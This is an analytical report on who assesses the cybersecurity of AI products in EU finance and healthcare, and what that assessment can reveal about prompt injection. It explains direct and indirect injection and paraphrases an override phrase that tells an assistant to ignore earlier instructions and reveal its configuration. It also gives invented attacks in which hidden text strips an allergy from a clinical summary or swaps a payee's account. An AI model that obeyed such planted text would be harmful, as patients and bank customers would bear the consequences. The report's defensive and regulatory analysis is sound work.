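# Third-party cybersecurity assessment of AI systems in finance and healthcare, and what it can show about prompt injection

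## Basic notions of conformity assessment and prompt injection

Conformity assessment is the procedure for establishing whether a product meets its legal requirements. In the European Union, makers of lifts, toys and pacemakers have for decades had to complete one before selling their products. Two 2024 laws extend the procedure to software in general. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for most hardware and software that connects to a device or a network. The AI Act sets requirements, including for cybersecurity, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of the product they are part of or what they are used for. Under both laws, some makers may assess their own products, while others must use an independent assessor.

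Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text. The attacker supplies text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions. A hospital or bank considering such software has good reason to ask how well it resists prompt injection. Whether a certificate or official marking is evidence of that resistance depends on who assessed the software and what the assessor had to check.

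### Assessment by the maker, the buyer or an outsider

In a first-party assessment, the maker checks its own product. In a second-party assessment, the buyer checks it, for example when a hospital's IT department sends the supplier a security questionnaire or tests a trial copy. In a third-party assessment, a body independent of both maker and buyer checks it.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a conformity assessment body, its top managers and its assessing staff may not design, manufacture, supply, purchase or maintain the products they assess. They may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence of judgement, and the pay of managers and assessing staff may not depend on the number or results of their assessments. However, the manufacturer chooses the body and pays its fees.

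Any competent security firm without a stake in the product could call itself a third party. A notified body is a third party that an EU member state has checked for competence, designated to carry out assessments under a given law, and notified to the European Commission and the other member states. Each designation covers particular procedures and kinds of product. The rules on designation under the Cyber Resilience Act have applied since 11 June 2026, and member states must strive to have enough notified bodies in place by 11 December 2026.

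Internal control is the legal name for conformity assessment by the manufacturer without an outside body. The manufacturer compiles a technical file containing a description of the design, a cybersecurity risk assessment and reports of the tests it ran. It must ensure that its development work and vulnerability handling meet the requirements. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity on its sole responsibility and keeps the file for ten years or the product's support period, whichever is longer. Authorities may ask for the file, but no outsider has to read it before the product goes on sale.

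Where a notified body takes part, the manufacturer has two main routes. In an EU-type examination, the body reads the technical file and supporting evidence, examines specimens of one or more critical parts of the product, and runs tests or has a laboratory run them. It then issues a certificate or refuses one with detailed reasons. The manufacturer remains responsible for ensuring that the products it sells match the examined type. Under full quality assurance, the body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for designing, testing and maintaining its products, and the manufacturer itself declares that the products comply. The product's class under the Act determines whether the manufacturer must take one of these routes.

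Every conformity assessment route ends with the CE marking, by which a manufacturer indicates that a product meets the Union requirements that apply to it. For software, the marking appears on the declaration of conformity or on the accompanying website. The manufacturer affixes it after either internal control or an outside examination. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a notified body's number follows the letters "CE" only if the manufacturer took the full quality assurance route, so a product that has passed an EU-type examination carries the same marking as one that nobody outside the company has examined. To tell them apart, a buyer has to check the full declaration of conformity, which must name any notified body involved and identify its certificate. The evaluation report behind an EU-type certificate is harder to obtain, because the notified body may release it to a buyer only with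 the manufacturer's agreement.

### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The legal requirements are broad. For example, the Cyber Resilience Act requires products to reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and to protect against unauthorised access by appropriate means. Technical standards specify what is appropriate for a given kind of product. European standardisation organisations, including CEN and CENELEC, draft these standards at the Commission's request. A European standard is harmonised once the Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal, the Union's legal gazette.

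A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and assessors start by assuming the product meets the requirements the standard covers. The effect is clearest in an EU-type examination, where the notified body checks that a manufacturer using the standard's solutions has applied them correctly. If the manufacturer has used other solutions, the body must judge whether they meet the legal requirement itself, which is harder and depends more on the assessor's skill. For some products, the use of a harmonised standard also determines whether the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

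The presumption of conformity covers only what the harmonised standard covers. For example, a standard on access control might specify how users log in and how the product encrypts its connections. A product that followed it would be presumed to conform on those points, but this would not establish how the product handles a malicious instruction inside a document that an authorised user has opened.

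Few standards can yet support the presumption. Mondaq's *Countdown To Compliance*, a legal briefing written after the Act's reporting duties began in September 2026, reported that the standards manufacturers need for self-assessment were not yet available. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* announces the publication of one standard, but the presumption applies only once the Commission has assessed that standard and cited it in the Official Journal.

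### Certificates, penetration tests and inspections

Suppliers often answer questions about product security with a certificate for a management system, such as one under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The certificate means that an auditor has examined how the organisation is run, including its policies, allocation of responsibilities and records, but a well-run company can still sell a product with a serious flaw.

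Standards bodies use "conformity assessment" more broadly than the Cyber Resilience Act does. CEN-CENELEC's technical report *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024) adopts an international definition that covers assessments of products, processes, systems, people and organisations. It lists separate standards for management-system certifiers, inspection bodies, testing bodies and product certifiers, and identifies the product-certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, as the preferred one for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. Full quality assurance under the Cyber Resilience Act resembles a management-system audit, but the notified body approves the quality system for particular products, and the system must ensure that those products meet the Act's requirements.

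In a penetration test, specialists try to break into a system within a scope and period agreed with the client, and report the weaknesses they find. The list may be short because the product is sound or because the testers had little time. The test has no legal effect of its own, but it can contribute to a conformity assessment. The technical file must contain reports of the tests that verified the product's conformity, and a notified body may also run or commission tests itself.

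Regulators exercise public power when they inspect companies. For example, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, empowers officials of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for certain AI systems, to enter business premises, examine and copy records and data, question staff and seal rooms, with police assistance if necessary. A notified body, which works on the manufacturer's application, has none of these powers. National market surveillance authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*.

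### How prompt injection works

Before a language model generates each reply, the surrounding software combines the standing instructions of the company that built the product, the user's request, the contents of any document the user has opened, and the results of earlier steps into a single sequence of text. The model then generates a continuation of that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to give the standing instructions priority over text found in a document. But the markers are part of the same sequence, and training makes the model likely, not certain, to follow that priority. The model may therefore treat a sentence in a document as an instruction if the sentence resembles one closely enough.

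Prompt injection is related to SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database code into a web form and a carelessly written program runs it. Programmers prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as code. A language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, and the defences that developers train into it make a successful attack less likely but do not rule it out.

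In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. For example, a customer might tell a bank's assistant to ignore all earlier instructions and print its confidential configuration. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the product. They plant instructions in material that the system will read later, such as a letter, an invoice or a web page, and an innocent user triggers the attack by asking for a summary. The user may never see the planted text, which can be white on a white page or stored in a part of the file that ordinary viewers do not display.

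Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get past a model's refusal training and obtain something the developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Prompt injection subverts the application built on the model, and the attacker may want something ordinary. A payment agent is supposed to pay invoices, for example, so refusal training gives no protection when only the account number is wrong. The techniques overlap, since an attacker can put a jailbreak phrase inside an injected text. Even so, a supplier's good results against jailbreaks do not show that its system resists injection.

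### What changes when the model can act

A language model by itself only produces text, so an injected instruction can only corrupt its answer, though this may still cause harm if someone relies on it. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools. The model writes a request in a fixed format that names a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a payment tool with an amount and an account number. The surrounding program executes the request and adds the result to the sequence of text, and the model goes on to the next step.

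An attacker who controls part of that sequence may be able to influence which requests the model writes. The program executes them with the permissions the operator gave the agent, so an attacker who cannot log in to the payment system gains some use of an account that can. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The damage depends on which tools the agent can use. For example, an agent that can read confidential records can leak them in this way only if it also has an outgoing channel, such as e-mail.

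### Two example products

The rest of this report uses two invented products as examples. The hospital assistant reads referral letters from family doctors and other hospitals. It drafts a note for the patient's record and any orders for tests, scans or medicines that the letter calls for. A clinician then reviews and signs them. The bank agent reads invoices that business customers receive from their suppliers, matches each one to a supplier on file and prepares the payment. An employee then releases the payment.

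An attacker might add one invisible line to a referral letter, instructing the hospital assistant to leave the patient's penicillin allergy out of its summary. The resulting note would look complete. In the bank's product, a hidden passage in an invoice might state that the supplier has changed banks and give a new account number. Fraudsters have long sent clerks letters with the same message, and a careful clerk phones the supplier to check. When the message is hidden, the clerk sees only an unremarkable invoice and a payment ready for release. Human approval is a safeguard in both products, but a weak one if the reviewer checks only that the draft looks plausible, or compares it with a page that doesn't show the planted text.

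Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act covers these examples depends partly on their technical form. According to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now*, software that users only reach remotely through a browser is not a "product with digital elements", the Act's term for the hardware and software it covers. Both examples therefore include a program installed on the customer's computers, which relies on a language model running on remote servers. That remote processing is part of the product if the product could not perform one of its functions without it, and if the manufacturer designed the processing software or had it designed under its responsibility. A model that another company develops and runs independently may fall outside this definition. The Act also excludes medical devices, so it does not cover the hospital assistant if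 the assistant's intended purpose makes it one.

### Dates of application

The Cyber Resilience Act already requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those affecting products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, manufacturers must submit an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available or, for severe incidents, within a month. The Act's main duties, including conformity assessment, will apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if it is substantially modified on or after that date, meaning changed in a way that affects its compliance or intended purpose.

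All of the AI Act's rules were originally due to apply by 2 August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The stated reasons were delays in preparing standards and in setting up national governance and assessment frameworks. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, and Annex I lists the product laws, including those on medical devices, that can bring an AI system into the high-risk category. Systems already on the market before the relevant date must comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

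| Date | Law | What begins to apply |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI systems under Annex III (listed uses) |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act | Main duties, including conformity assessment and CE marking |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act | Duties for high-risk AI systems under Annex I (regulated products) |

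## When the Cyber Resilience Act requires an outside assessor

Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whether a manufacturer needs an outside assessor depends on the product's main function, regardless of the sector that uses it. The Act lists 19 categories of important product in class I, four in class II, and three categories of critical product. No category refers to hospitals or banks, and none covers AI systems in general. The bank agent fits none of them, and neither does the hospital assistant, assuming that it is not a medical device and that the Act applies to it. Their manufacturers may therefore use internal control instead of an outside assessor, even though the assistant handles patients' records and the agent prepares payments.

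Most of the listed categories are security products or basic computing infrastructure. Class I includes password managers, browsers, operating systems, antivirus software and routers, along with some consumer goods such as connected toys and smart door locks. Class II covers firewalls, systems that detect or block intrusions, tamper-resistant chips, and software that runs several virtual computers on one machine. The critical categories are secured hardware devices, smart meter gateways and smartcards. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025), which describes each category in technical terms, names payment terminals and payment cards as examples of critical products. A payment terminal is a critical product regardless of what kind of business uses it.

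### Core functionality

A product belongs to a category if the product as a whole has that category's core functionality. Extra functions do not by themselves take it out, so a router with a built-in firewall can still count as a router. A product may also be able to do everything a category describes and still fall outside it. A smartphone contains an operating system and often a password manager, but the European Commission generally treats it as neither, because people buy and use it as a phone. The manufacturer makes this judgement when it chooses an assessment procedure, and a market surveillance authority may later disagree.

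Two of the technical descriptions cover products built around AI. The browser category includes browsers with an integrated AI agent. The smart home virtual assistant category covers products that take requests in ordinary language and then give access to other services or control connected devices. Both categories are in class I, so a voice assistant that switches on the lights at home faces stricter assessment than an assistant that drafts medication orders in a hospital.

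Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a category of products can be listed if the products perform functions critical to the security of other products, networks or services, or if attackers who manipulate them could harm many other products or the health, security or safety of users. These criteria only guide decisions about what to list, and a product that meets them remains an ordinary product until its category is listed. This applies even to hospital software that processes personal data, which the second criterion includes as an example of a central system function. The Commission can add a category, such as AI agents, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. Where appropriate, it must then give manufacturers at least 12 months to adapt, unless the matter is urgent.

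### Assessment routes for each category

Article 32 of the Act allows the manufacturer of an ordinary product to choose internal control, an EU-type examination, full quality assurance or, where a suitable scheme exists, a European cybersecurity certificate. The Act also allows any organisation to set stricter security requirements for the products it buys, so a bank could make an outside examination a condition of purchase.

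For an important product in class I, internal control is available only if the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications, or a European certification scheme at assurance level "substantial" or higher. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself, but only if the standardisation organisations have refused its request for a standard, missed the deadline or delivered a standard that does not comply with the request, and if it expects no suitable standard within a reasonable time. A manufacturer that has applied these instruments only in part, or that has none to apply, must go to a notified body.

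The shortage of standards can therefore force class I manufacturers to use an outside assessor. If no harmonised standard or substitute is available for a password manager when the main duties begin, its manufacturer will need an outside assessor, however careful its own work has been. Once a suitable standard exists, the manufacturer can assess the product itself if it follows the standard in full, but will generally still need an outside assessor if it does not.

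The Act is less clear about how much the assessor must examine when a manufacturer has followed only part of a standard. Under Article 32(2), the product goes to a notified body "with regard to those essential cybersecurity requirements". That phrase could mean all the Act's security requirements, or only those for which the manufacturer has not applied a standard. On the narrower reading, a notified body might, for example, examine how a browser handles updates and leave the manufacturer to assess the rest.

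A manufacturer of a class II product needs an outside assessment even if it follows a standard. The options are an EU-type examination, full quality assurance, or a European certificate at level "substantial" or higher.

The Commission may require critical products to have a European cybersecurity certificate. It must first assess the effect on the market, and a certification scheme covering the category must be available to manufacturers. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, mention an existing scheme that covers these categories and is based on the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. If the Commission has not required a certificate, critical products follow the class II rules.

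As an exception, manufacturers of free and open-source software in a class I or class II category may use internal control even without applying a standard, provided that they publish the technical documentation when they place the product on the market. Outsiders can then read it, but no one is required to. The exception does not cover the critical categories.

### What the assessor does

For an EU-type examination, the manufacturer applies to one notified body and declares in writing that it has not made the same application to another. The evidence it submits with the technical file includes, where necessary, test results from its own laboratory or one working on its behalf.

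The notified body then checks that the specimens match the documentation and identifies which parts of the design follow a standard, since what its tests must establish depends on which parts do. Annex VIII of the Act calls for "appropriate examinations and tests" but does not specify them, so the assessor, guided by any relevant standard, largely decides whether to attack a product with injected text and how hard to try.

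After issuing a certificate, the notified body must periodically audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities and keep track of changes in the state of the art that suggest the approved product may no longer comply. The manufacturer must report any modification that may affect compliance and obtain additional approval for it. The notified body must also inform other notified bodies of certificates it has refused or withdrawn, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to hide a refusal by applying elsewhere.

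Under full quality assurance, the notified body examines how the manufacturer works. The application contains the technical documentation for one model in each product category and a description of the quality system, which covers design methods, responsibilities, and what tests staff will run and how often. At least one member of the audit team must have experience assessing the technology concerned. The team visits the manufacturer's premises, if it has any, and reviews the documentation to judge whether the manufacturer can identify the legal requirements and carry out the necessary tests. After approval, the notified body audits the manufacturer periodically, with access to development and testing sites and to test records. The manufacturer must tell the notified body about intended changes to the quality system.

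The two routes can therefore produce different evidence about prompt injection. In an EU-type examination, the notified body may itself test how well the product resists injection. Under full quality assurance, Annex VIII does not require the body to test the product. An auditor could approve a manufacturer that has a sound procedure for testing against injected instructions without knowing how often those instructions succeed. Full quality assurance has an advantage for software that changes every few weeks, because the auditor examines the process that produces each new version. The manufacturer may choose either route to satisfy the Act.

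### Products that are also high-risk AI systems

The AI Act has its own conformity assessment procedures. Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI for most of the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the exception. For these, the Act can require a notified body to examine the provider's quality management system and technical documentation under Annex VII. When the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI introduced codes for the kinds of system that a notified body may assess, biometrics was the only Annex III use to receive them. AI systems in products such as medical devices follow the procedure in the relevant product law.

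The Omnibus also changed who is responsible for some of these outside assessments. A company that develops both a biometric system and the general-purpose model it runs on generally applies to the Commission. A notified body carries out the assessment on the Commission's behalf, and the company pays for it.

If a product falls under both the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act, Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act makes the AI Act's assessment procedure apply to the security requirements of both. An ordinary product may therefore need an outside assessor. A notified body that assesses a biometric system under the AI Act may also check it against the Cyber Resilience Act if the national authority has confirmed that the body meets that Act's conditions for assessors.

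Article 12(3) of the Cyber Resilience Act keeps the outside assessor for some products that the AI Act alone would let manufacturers assess themselves. One example is a network management system, a class I product, whose AI component makes it high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act. If its manufacturer has not fully applied a standard, the Cyber Resilience Act requires a notified body, but the AI Act allows internal control. In that case, the notified body assesses the product against the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the manufacturer assesses compliance with the AI Act's other requirements. This rule is meant to prevent the AI Act's procedure from reducing the level of assurance for important and critical products (Recital 51). If the manufacturer has fully applied a standard and would not have needed a notified body, it may use internal control for both laws.

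Under Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if the product and the manufacturer's vulnerability handling meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements, and the declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that the AI Act requires. The system must still meet the AI Act's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness. Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which the Digital Omnibus on AI added in July 2026, states the same rule and refers back to these conditions.

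Neither provision requires an outsider to confirm that the conditions are met. Where internal control applies, the manufacturer supports its claim to meet the cybersecurity requirements of both laws with its own assessment and declaration. A buyer therefore cannot infer from a high-risk system's compliance with both laws that any outside assessor examined its security.

### The decision procedure

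These rules can be applied to a particular product in the following order.

1. Check that the Act applies. Someone must supply the product on the Union market in the course of a commercial activity, and its intended or foreseeable use must include a connection to a device or network.
2. Check the exclusions. The Act leaves out medical devices, certain vehicles, certified aviation products, marine equipment, and products developed exclusively for national security or defence. Other rules determine who assesses these.
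3. Compare the core functionality of the whole product with the categories in Annexes III and IV, using the Commission's technical descriptions.
4. Find the route for that category.
   - Ordinary product: internal control is enough.
   - Class I: internal control is enough only if the manufacturer has fully applied harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certification scheme.
   - Class II: the manufacturer needs a notified body or a suitable European certificate.
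   - Critical product: the manufacturer needs a European certificate if the Commission has made one compulsory. Otherwise the class II rules apply.
   - Free and open-source software in class I or II: internal control is enough if the manufacturer publishes the technical documentation.
5. Check whether the product is also a high-risk AI system. If it is, the AI Act's procedure replaces the result of step 4, unless the AI Act allows internal control and step 4 requires a notified body or certificate. In that case, the result of step 4 stands for the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.

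### Difficult cases

A browser with a built-in agent is in class I because the European Commission's description names it, but it is less certain when an agent with a built-in browser also counts as a browser. If the bank agent logged in to suppliers' websites to collect invoices, it would use browser technology, but it would remain an ordinary product because its core functionality is preparing payments. A general-purpose agent that carries out any task a user gives it on the web is harder to classify. The Commission describes browsers as software that lets end users access, display and interact with web content. A manufacturer could argue that its agent does the browsing and the user only receives the result, while an authority could reply that the user is still interacting with the web through the product. Both kinds of product read untrusted web pages and so face the same risk of indirect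 prompt injection, but only the one that counts as a browser may need an outside assessor.

Security-monitoring software whose language model takes action is harder to classify. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Cypriot company Clone Systems prepared its product SEUXDR for the Act. Three of the paper's five authors work for the company. Programs on customers' computers send log data to a central manager, which raises alerts. A language model reads the alerts and selects responses, which the programs carry out through a component that accepts only approved commands. Logs often contain text that an attacker can influence, such as a user name typed into a login page, so they are a plausible route for indirect prompt injection. The team listed prompt manipulation as a threat.

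Koutidis and colleagues classed SEUXDR as a security information and event management (SIEM) system, software that collects data from many sources and analyses it for signs of attack. SIEM systems are in class I, and the team chose internal control. They explain that products in class II or the critical categories would need third-party assessment, but they omit the condition for class I, which is that the manufacturer must have fully applied a harmonised standard, common specifications or a certification scheme to use internal control. They do not claim to have done this, and they took their controls from their own compliance platform and a published catalogue. On those facts, class I status alone would not entitle the company to use internal control.

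SEUXDR's classification is also open to question. The product detects intrusions on individual computers and responds to them. The European Commission puts host-based intrusion detection in class II, along with detection systems that actively respond to intrusions. If this is SEUXDR's core functionality, the company would ordinarily need a notified body or a certificate, whatever standards it follows. However, the Commission generally excludes software for orchestrating and automating security responses from the SIEM category, even if it can do everything a SIEM system does. The language model's freedom to act affects the classification only insofar as it shows what the product is mainly for.

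Clone Systems might still be able to use internal control under the open-source exception. SEUXDR has two open-source repositories. If the whole product qualifies as free and open-source software, Clone Systems could assess it itself in either class, provided it publishes the technical documentation. Koutidis and colleagues do not rely on this exception.

Their study is useful evidence of what a manufacturer's own preparation contains. The team identified 30 risks, 12 of them critical. Its platform divides the Act into 42 objectives, and the team linked 65 controls to 27 of them. For the language model, it collected decision logs, records of human approval, a test of the emergency stop and a plan for reversing actions. It also ran five scanners, which list software components and look for known vulnerabilities, insecure code, and weaknesses in the web interface and network. These are conventional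 security checks, and none measures how often injected text changes the model's choice of action. No outside assessor took part, and the company had not yet completed its declaration of conformity. The team says that matching controls to objectives does not guarantee conformity.

Health wearables are the clearest evidence that a product's sector does not determine whether it needs an outside assessor. A fitness tracker or smartwatch that monitors health and is not a medical device is in class I, so it needs an outside assessor unless its manufacturer has fully applied standards or one of the alternatives. If the manufacturer adds a language model that comments on the wearer's sleep and heart rate, the assessment covers the whole product, including any remote processing that falls within the Act's definition. A similar chatbot sold as a separate phone app does not fit this category because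 it is not worn.

An ordinary product remains ordinary even if it contains an important component. The European Commission gives the example of a news app with an embedded browser. The same reasoning applies if the bank agent includes a login module or a firewall. The manufacturer must still ensure the whole product meets the requirements and exercise due diligence over components from other suppliers. This may mean checking a component for a CE marking, reviewing its security update history, searching vulnerability databases or running further tests.

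A stand-alone filter that screens text for prompt injection before it reaches a language model might count as a firewall, since that category includes application firewalls. However, the category's description refers to preventing unauthorised access by restricting network traffic and does not mention language models. If the category does cover such a filter, its manufacturer would need a notified body or certificate under the class II rules, but the manufacturer of a bank agent with the same filter built in could still use internal control. The outside assessment would then cover only the filter and would not show whether it protects the payments that the agent prepares.

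A purely hosted service is outside the Act because its users receive no product. For cloud services, the Cyber Resilience Act refers to a separate directive on network security, which applies to medium-sized and large providers. If the supplier of a hosted payment agent also gives customers a desktop program that depends on the service, the Act applies to the program and to the supplier's own remote processing behind it. The Act can therefore cover one agent and not another, even if both have the same model and the same access to payments. The European Commission issued guidance on this boundary in July 2026. According to its *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, the guidance is not binding, contains 67 practical examples, and also covers open-source software.

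Software that an organisation builds for itself also appears to be outside the Act, though the text is explicit only for public administrations. For a private bank, this conclusion follows from the definitions. The Act covers products made available on the market, which means supplied for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and a bank that writes an agent for its own staff does not supply it to anyone else. If the bank commissions the agent from a software company, that company supplies a product and the Act applies. It is less clear whether the Act applies to a technology subsidiary that builds the agent for other companies in the same banking group, since supply can count as commercial even when it is free of charge. The AI Act, by contrast, also covers systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, so a bank that builds a high-risk system in-house must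 still carry out that Act's conformity assessment.

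## Who assesses AI in medical devices and hospital software

If the hospital assistant is a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to it, because the Act excludes all products covered by the EU's Medical Device Regulation or its regulation on in vitro diagnostic devices, such as blood tests. According to the Act's recitals, both regulations already require manufacturers to manage security risks throughout a product's life, and both set out their own assessment procedures.

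Because of this exclusion, a high-risk AI medical device cannot use the shortcut open to products that the Cyber Resilience Act covers, so it must meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements directly.

Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would amend both regulations, lists diagnosis, treatment, monitoring and prediction of disease as examples of medical purposes. Authorities look for the intended purpose in the manufacturer's label, instructions and advertising. Two products that use the same language model can therefore fall under different laws because their manufacturers describe them differently.

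### Security requirements for medical devices

Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation contains the safety and performance requirements for all devices. Three of them mention security explicitly:

- Section 17.2 requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account information security, verification and validation.
- Section 17.4 requires them to specify the minimum hardware, network characteristics and IT security measures that the software needs to run as intended.
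- Section 18.8 requires them to protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it from working as intended.

Access controls do little against a planted instruction in a referral letter, because an authorised clinician opens the letter. Section 1 of Annex I covers this case better, because it requires devices to be safe and their risks to be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to the patient. MDCG's *Guidance on Cybersecurity for medical devices* (2019), endorsed by a coordination group of member state representatives, advises manufacturers to include security problems in the risk assessment even where a requirement does not mention security. A planted line that causes an assistant to omit a penicillin allergy is a security problem that endangers a patient.

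The guidance recommends that manufacturers model threats from an attacker's point of view, rank the vulnerabilities they find and choose protective measures. They should first reduce risks through secure design, then add protective measures, and finally inform and train users about the remaining risks. A manufacturer that only told clinicians to check the original letter would be skipping the first two steps. It also could not simply leave the hospital to screen letters, because MDCG says that a device should depend as little as possible on the security of its surroundings, and that those surroundings should not compensate for the device's vulnerabilities without sufficient justification.

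Testing is the main way to verify security under the guidance. The suggested methods include vulnerability scanning, penetration testing and fuzz testing, which feeds a program many malformed inputs. The section on testing sets no pass mark. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk and weigh benefits against risks for the device as a whole, rather than for each security risk separately. A manufacturer could therefore record that prompt injection sometimes succeeds and still conclude that the device's benefits outweigh its risks. The notified body would have to judge whether that conclusion is reasonable.

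The guidance was published in December 2019 and revised in July 2020, before hospitals could buy assistants built on today's language models. Its indicative list of 18 security capabilities includes automatic logoff, malware detection and confidential transmission, but no measure that limits what text inside a document can make the software do. The guidance is not legally binding, but *From Principles to Practice*, a paper giving feedback on it, describes it as the most widely accepted framework for the cybersecurity of connected medical devices in the EU.

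### Risk class and the notified body

The Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The manufacturer of a class I device assesses it without a notified body, unless the device is sterile, has a measuring function or is a reusable surgical instrument. Manufacturers of devices in the higher classes need a notified body, even if they follow every relevant harmonised standard.

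Rule 11 in Annex VIII of the regulation puts software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions in class IIa or higher. Such software is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa or IIb, and all other device software is in class I. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the current rule leaves almost no device software in class I.

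The class also affects how closely the notified body looks at each product. The body usually audits the manufacturer's quality management system and reviews technical documentation. It reviews the documentation for every class III device, but for most class IIa and IIb devices it reviews only a representative sample. A class IIa product can therefore go on sale with a notified body's number beside its CE marking before the body has read that product's documentation. A hospital would have to ask the manufacturer whether the sample included the product.

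When the regulation took effect in 2021, the small number of notified bodies created bottlenecks. The European Commission counted 51 of them for medical devices in December 2025.

### AI Act requirements within the device procedure

The AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device requires third-party assessment. This criterion covers software in class IIa and above, but not class I.

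Providers do not need a separate assessment for the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced Article 43(3) of the Act in July 2026. Under the new text, the provider follows the device procedure, and the notified body checks the Act's requirements as part of it. The notified body also assesses the quality management system that the Act requires, which the provider may combine with its existing system for devices.

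Article 43(3) of the AI Act gives the notified body several powers from Annex VII that could help it examine prompt injection. The body may demand further evidence or tests from the provider. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body must carry out adequate tests itself. It may also obtain access to the trained model, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient. When a hospital product runs on another company's model, as many do, the provider and the model's supplier must specify in a written agreement what information and technical access the provider needs to comply.

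The new text also clarifies that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Some product laws allow manufacturers to assess a product themselves if they have followed harmonised standards. Manufacturers keep that option when they add a high-risk AI component if they also apply harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for such systems. This makes little difference to medical software, because the Medical Device Regulation offers no such option for class IIa or above.

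Annex III of the AI Act also lists some uses of medical software, including the triage of emergency patients. If triage software is a medical device, its provider follows the device procedure.

Existing notified bodies for devices may check the AI requirements if the authority that notified them has already verified certain conditions, including their independence and their staff's knowledge of AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to the recitals, their interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, which would end it about six months before the high-risk duties for devices begin in August 2028. Article 43(3) itself only requires them to apply by the deadline, and does not cover what happens if an authority is still considering an application when the duties begin. To speed up designation, the European Parliament and Council let bodies apply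 once under both laws, but only where the device law establishes a procedure for this.

The Commission may also narrow what notified bodies check. By 2 August 2027, it must adopt delegated acts specifying where AI Act requirements can be limited because a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. These can include the cybersecurity requirements. If the Commission decided that Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation gave equivalent protection for cybersecurity, assessors could rely on the device requirements instead. However, any limitation must preserve the AI Act's overall level of protection, and the explicit security provisions in the Medical Device Regulation's Annex I mainly cover secure development and unauthorised access.

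### The hospital assistant under three intended purposes

Suppose first that the manufacturer sells the assistant only for transcription. It types up dictation and copies text from letters into the record without selecting or interpreting anything. It is probably not a medical device, because separate MDCG guidance on classifying software excludes programs that only store, transmit or search for data. The assistant would then be an ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act, and the manufacturer could assess it itself.

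A summary is harder to classify, because the software leaves out some of the original text. If a clinician uses the summary to decide on treatment, Rule 11 puts the assistant in class IIa or higher. The manufacturer could describe the assistant as an administrative aid that shortens letters for filing, and tell clinicians to read the originals before deciding. An authority might reply that hospitals buy summaries so that clinicians can read less, especially if the manufacturer advertises that the assistant saves them time. The case for treating the assistant as a device is stronger when it shows the summary to a clinician who is about to treat the patient.

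An assistant that recommends treatment is a medical device of at least class IIa. It may be class III if a wrong recommendation, such as penicillin for an allergic patient, could kill.

| Intended purpose | Likely legal status | Assessor before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Ordinary product under the Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer |
| Summaries for filing | Arguably an ordinary product | Manufacturer |
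| Summaries for clinical decisions | Medical device, class IIa or higher | Notified body |
| Treatment recommendations | Medical device, class IIa to III | Notified body |

A planted line of text could remove a patient's allergy from a summary just as easily whether the summary is for filing or for clinical use, but only the product for clinical use would need an outside assessor.

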